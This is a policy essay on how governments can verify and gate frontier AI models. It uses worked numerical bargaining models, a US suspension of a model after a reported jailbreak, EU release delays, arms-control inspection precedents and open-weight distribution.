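The American order ended public access to Fable within about five hours of the letter's arrival, much faster than the European Commission's procedure for fines allows. The argument for speed in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* is that if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access and judge the technical merits afterwards.

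That argument is sound as long as officials don't know how serious the problem is. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a reported jailbreak is serious. Leaving a serious one open would cause €100 million of extra harm a day, while switching the model off would cost its users €10 million a day. The expected harm from waiting is €30 million a day, so the regulator should switch the model off.

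It then checks whether weaker models, already on sale, can do the same thing. Suppose they can in 90% of harmless cases and 10% of serious ones. If the weaker models match the result, the chance that the jailbreak is serious falls to about 4.5%:

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.045.

The expected harm from reopening is now €4.5 million a day, less than the cost of staying closed. If the weaker models failed, the chance would rise to about 79%, and the gate should stay shut. A weak finding can therefore justify closing a gate for the day or two that such a check takes, but not for much longer. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had already made this comparison. If CAISI could confirm it within a few days, the public evidence does not justify keeping Fable offline for 19 days. Officials may have had better evidence that they have not made public.

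Cutting off access first also gave the government leverage. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of more than $900 billion, and within three weeks it had built a new safeguard and promised broader cooperation. OpenAI accepted limits that nobody had ordered. When a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal".

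Hospitals, banks and security teams outside the United States lost access overnight, though their governments had no part in the dispute. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Financial Times that export controls were "very poorly suited" to the purpose, because they cut off allies just when they needed the models for defence. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* predicts that the episode will push other countries towards building their own models or relying on open ones, many of them Chinese. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the cutoff had undercut the government's programme for selling American AI abroad, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

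The order may also have given developers less reason to agree to testing before release. Anthropic had let the government test Fable and, by several accounts, had its approval, but the order cut off access to the model three days after launch. Officials need to be able to act on problems that earlier tests missed. But a developer gains little from passing a test if officials can override the result because of a competitor's or investor's report, without stating how serious a weakness must be to justify this. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wants a law that sets out the procedure.

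## What ends a deadlock and what prolongs it

Anthropic and the US Commerce Department settled their dispute over Fable in less than three weeks, while American warships stayed away from New Zealand for more than 30 years. Much of the difference comes from how badly each side wanted access and what it would have had to give up to get it.

Let *V* be what access is worth to a developer, *c* the cost of exposing its internals, *f* the chance that its system fails the check, and *L* what it loses if that happens. The developer opens up when

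*V* > *c* + *fL*.

Suppose a developer values access at 100 and sees a 0.2 chance of failing verification, which would mean a loss of 100. Its expected loss from failing is then 20. If exposing its internals would add a loss of 60, the total is 80, which is less than access is worth, so the developer agrees to inspection. If exposure would add 90, the total is 110 and the developer refuses, even though it thinks its system would probably pass. An inspection that protects its secrets and reduces the loss from exposure to 30 brings the total down to 50, so the developer agrees.

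The model also shows that a refusal reveals more when the developer loses less from exposure. If the loss is 90, this developer refuses when it sees more than a 10% chance of failing, but if the loss is 30, it refuses only when it sees more than a 70% chance.

*V* is what the developer gains by allowing access to the system's internals instead of refusing. Under an open default, the developer already has access to the market, so *V* may be no more than the fine it expects to avoid.

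The gatekeeper also has a choice, between admitting the system unverified and going without it. Let *B* be the benefit of having the system, *q* the chance that it is unsafe, and *H* the harm it would then do. The gatekeeper admits the system unverified if *B* > *qH*. If the benefit is 50 and the harm is 400, a 10% chance that the system is unsafe gives an expected harm of 40, and the gatekeeper admits it. At 18% the expected harm is 72, and the gatekeeper goes without. In the earlier example of 100 systems, the chance that a system was unsafe rose from 10% to 18% once its developer stayed silent, so a refusal can be enough to change the gatekeeper's decision.

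### Seven ways out

A deadlock lasts as long as the developer prefers to keep the system's internals secret and the gatekeeper prefers to go without the system. It ends when one of them changes its mind or both stop trying to reach an agreement.

| Way out | What changes | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Protected disclosure | Exposure costs less | Google let outsiders test Gemini in an enclave that hid its weights |
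| Trusted reviewer | Exposure costs less, and the gatekeeper sees less risk if it believes the reviewer | METR read confidential material at Anthropic |
| Gatekeeper's own judgment | The gatekeeper sees less risk without the developer's help | New Zealand cleared the USS Sampson without asking what it carried |
| Change in the facts | There is less to hide and less to fear | Britain took tactical nuclear weapons off its ships and could visit New Zealand again |
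| Withdrawal | Both sides go without | The US Navy stopped visiting New Zealand |
| Quiet non-enforcement | The gatekeeper admits the system unverified and keeps the rule on paper | Japan tacitly let nuclear-armed ships call at its ports |
| Coercion | Refusing costs more | The Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to build a new safeguard and promise wider cooperation |

The Gemini test and METR's reviews show that developers will reveal more when the terms protect them. Neither ended a formal deadlock, because market access did not depend on either.

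Protected inspection persuades developers that refuse because they have secrets to keep, but not those that know they would fail. In the example, a developer certain of failing would lose 130 in total by agreeing to inspection, even with the loss from exposure reduced to 30, so it still refuses. To change that, the gatekeeper would have to add a penalty of more than 30 for refusing. Without protection, the loss from exposure is 90 and the penalty would have to exceed 90, so offering protected inspection lets the gatekeeper use a much smaller penalty.

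Quiet non-enforcement is hard to distinguish from a slow start. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that 20 EU-required training-data summaries were missing when enforcement began in August 2026. Gaps on the first day are little evidence of non-enforcement. If the summaries were still missing a year later and the European Commission had done nothing, the duty would be mostly nominal.

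Precedent helps prolong a deadlock, because a developer that opens up to one small country may face later inspections elsewhere too. Small gatekeepers can make opening up worthwhile by sharing an inspection. Suppose a market is worth 20 to the developer, which would lose 20 if it failed the inspection there and 30 from exposure whether or not it passed. With a 0.2 chance of failure, its expected loss is 34, so it stays out. If six such markets accept one inspection, access is worth 120 and the expected loss is 54, so it opens up. However, a mistake by the inspector would then affect all six markets.

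Pride can also prolong a deadlock, as it did when David Lange feared that admitting the Buchanan would look like a surrender. Wording that lets both sides keep their stated policies can help, as it did in Denmark, but not if the developer isn't free to agree, as when the White House asked American companies to keep new models from British testers.

### Models delayed or withheld in Europe

AI companies usually withdraw from a market less completely than the US Navy did. They release a model late, or skip one and return with the next. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, counted such cases among 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI compared each release with the model's US release and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any gap.

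The four companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The most capable model of the day always reached the UK on time. In the EU, Anthropic released the web version of Claude 3 Opus 71 days late while it was the top model, but developers there could use it through the API from the start.

Delays became less common. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. But some of the models that mattered most, including Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, went only to selected organisations. GovAI suggested that American security concerns might now limit European access more than European regulation does.

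GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only after the study period.

These figures don't show how many models would have arrived late anyway, and outsiders mostly see only the reasons companies choose to give. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that technology companies increasingly name EU rules as the main reason for late releases. That may often be true, but the claim also helps them lobby against the rules. Most of these cases were probably not deadlocks over verification. A company can hold back a model because it is unsure whether the law let it train on personal data, even if nobody has asked to inspect the model.

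GovAI offers two explanations for the decline. The companies became more commercial, which would raise the value of access, and regulators clarified the law, which would lower the risk of failing. The count doesn't show how much either change contributed, and it leaves out any delay that affected the United States as much as Europe.

John Lidiard, who co-wrote the report, told Markeviciute that policymakers should consider the risk of delay when they design rules. That is reasonable, but to judge whether a delay was worthwhile, regulators also need to know what harm the rule prevented in the meantime, which GovAI did not try to measure.

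### Inspection between rivals

A developer may fear that a regulator will leak its secrets, but the regulator is rarely a competitor. In an agreement between rivals, though, the inspector works for a competitor or an enemy. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the risk of exposing secrets to an enemy is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

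An arms-control deal needs monitoring that is likely enough to catch cheating to deter it. But the monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, their condition for deterring a secret violation is

(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*))*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one period, *τ* the chance that monitoring catches the attempt, *S* the reward for compliance that the cheater would lose, *G* the gain from the new weapons, and *k* the cost of trying. Suppose an attempt has a 20% chance of success, the gain is 50, the cost is 2 and the reward is 10. The right side is then 8 and the left side is 2 + 8*τ*, so monitoring has to catch at least 75% of attempts.

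If a deal requires inspections that catch at least 75% of violations, but any inspection that catches more than 60% would expose too many military secrets, no deal is possible. If the two sides can redesign the inspections to catch up to 80% without exposing too many secrets, they can agree on any detection rate between 75% and 80%.

The United States and the Soviet Union managed a redesign of this kind in the 1980s, when they negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised they couldn't accept the proposal either. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, with a sensor at one factory that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

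States have also avoided the problem by limiting only what they could see for themselves. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s capped battleships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, and spies could easily count them. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, which Britain resisted, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material were.

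Iraq shows what can happen when the two requirements conflict. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them later. It still obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In the bargaining model, Iraq's chance of failing the check was fairly low, but exposure would have done it great harm. American officials read its obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the mistake contributed to the 2003 war.

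### Would AI be easier or harder to inspect?

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studied 24 military technologies and found two properties that make inspection difficult. Inspectors have to look harder when the military version closely resembles the civilian one, and they see more that has nothing to do with the deal when a country uses the technology widely. Nuclear material for power stations looks much like material for bombs, but few other activities depend on it, so states could accept intrusive inspections. Drones and cyber weapons have both properties, and states have made almost no agreements to limit such technologies.

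Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have both problems. The same model can plan deliveries or military operations, and inspecting it could reveal much about other weapons and products. Petrie and colleagues add that the transparency required by today's methods could speed up the transfer of technology between rivals. This risk is greater with model weights than with missiles, because an inspector could copy the weights but couldn't take a missile home.

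Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, but they are more hopeful about a narrower limit on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They expect a project to build it to need data centres so large that they would be visible by satellite. Little else in the country would depend on the project until it succeeded.

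They also think that monitoring could be enough even if it were far from perfect, because a race would be so dangerous that neither side would want to race alone. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, a state gets 10*p* on average by holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) by racing, so it should hold back whenever *p* is above 1/9.

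This conclusion depends on valuing racing alone at 2. If leaders believed it was worth 12, they would race even if they were sure the other side would hold back. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to fear a race, but American officials still talk about the lead over China as something to protect. Katzke and Futerman's argument about satellites also has a weakness, because satellite images can show where a large data centre is but not whether it is training a new model or serving customers.

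*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that limits on computing would not be enough either, because progress would continue through better data and algorithms. It therefore asks how governments could also check a ban on some kinds of research. Research would be much harder for inspectors to count than physical weapons such as battleships.

Baker is cautiously hopeful about AI inspections because of the record of nuclear ones. The strongest inspection system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, and each grew out of a weaker one. Baker expects the same to be possible for large-scale training if states first develop ways to inspect AI chips without exposing the data on them, and start with a limited system that they can strengthen later. On this evidence, the tradeoff between inspection and secrecy looks manageable for a cap on the largest training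 runs, but harsher than for most weapons if states want to limit research or military uses.

### Restraint that depends on a rival

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that the industry's proposals depend on rivals joining in and, to some extent, on governments. Amodei ranked possible international agreements from easiest to hardest. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Next came testing models before release, and then a "speed limit" on models that improve themselves. DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility* reports that he compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles, and ranked a pause or general limit on the pace of development as the hardest.

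The comparison is weaker for verification than for strategy. Satellites could count missile silos, but they can't observe how fast a model improves. Testing the models a rival sells wouldn't be enough either, because, as Baker and colleagues point out, it would miss models the rival uses only in private.

Rival laboratories could admit the same reviewer, an option that rival states often lack. The reviewer would tell each company only whether the other was keeping to the limit. Coe and Vaynman regard a third-party monitor as a way to avoid the tradeoff altogether, provided both sides trust it to report cheating and keep everything else secret. METR already has employee-level access at Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators such access. But a reviewer that knew two competitors' methods would be a tempting target for spies.

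States can also agree to limit behaviour, which Vaynman and Volpe suggest for technologies too hard to inspect. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Other countries might learn of a violation only after an attack, and perhaps not even then, because a strike looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved it.

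Agreements to pause can also become harder to keep as they go on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop improving their AI models but keep adding chips. The more chips a country has, the faster it could catch up or pull ahead if it secretly restarted, and the less time its rival would have to respond. Deterring a restart then takes more monitoring, and the agreement fails once that monitoring costs more than either side gains from cooperating.

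In Gan's example, when the pause starts, the follower would need 12 months to catch the leader. Two years later, it would need only 5.74 months. The agreement holds until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost would prevent an agreement from the start. If both sides instead did a matching, verified amount of safety research, the agreement would last until month 25.5. All of these are much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test.

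The exact number of months depends on assumed figures, so it shouldn't guide a treaty. The direction of the result seems more reliable, and it suggests that a long pause should also limit growth in chips. That would mean stopping rivals from building data centres that they could also use for harmless work.

### Models that change during the talks

A regulator negotiating with a single developer also has limited time, because developers replace models quickly. Suppose a model will be on sale for 180 days and access for that time is worth 100 to its developer. If talks take 90 days, access for the remaining time is worth only 50. A developer that would have accepted a loss of 60 from revealing the model's internals on the first day will now refuse.

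The talks may also succeed only after a newer model is out, as happened with ENISA and Mythos 5. A regulator can avoid some of this delay by agreeing on terms for a whole series of models, as the Commerce Department did when it obtained Anthropic's promises about future releases. It would then have to negotiate again only when something important changed, such as the safeguards or the developer's security.

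### Weights that anyone can download

A gatekeeper can't do much to keep out models whose developers publish the weights. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, points out that people could still download DeepSeek's weights from Hugging Face and other sites after Italy's order against the company. CEPS wants the EU to place duties on such platforms. This would make the files harder to find, but CEPS notes that copies also spread through mirrors and file-sharing networks.

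A gatekeeper has more control over its own purchases. In October 2026 the US government told its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, pointed out that Microsoft already offered DeepSeek's R1 model to customers on its own cloud. The ban and Microsoft's offer can be partly reconciled, because an American host can keep users' data away from DeepSeek, which answers one of the concerns behind the ban. But the host can't remove a flaw that DeepSeek trained into the weights.

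Publishing a model's weights makes claims about its capabilities much easier to check. It also makes safety claims that depend on safeguards nearly worthless, because anyone with the weights can try to train the safeguards away.

Downloadable models also change what a gatekeeper gains by keeping a closed model out. In the earlier example, admitting a silent developer's system would cause an expected harm of 73 and bring a benefit of 50. If attackers could already get four-fifths of the same help from a downloadable model, keeping the closed one out would prevent only about 15 of that harm, so the gatekeeper would do better to admit it.

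CEPS estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about six months. It bases this partly on the Chatbot Arena ranking, where the top closed model led the top open one by only 3.3%, but that ranking is weak evidence about hacking ability. The gap may be longer for dangerous abilities. A gatekeeper that keeps out a strong hacking model should still assume that it has months, not years, to fix the software that model could attack.
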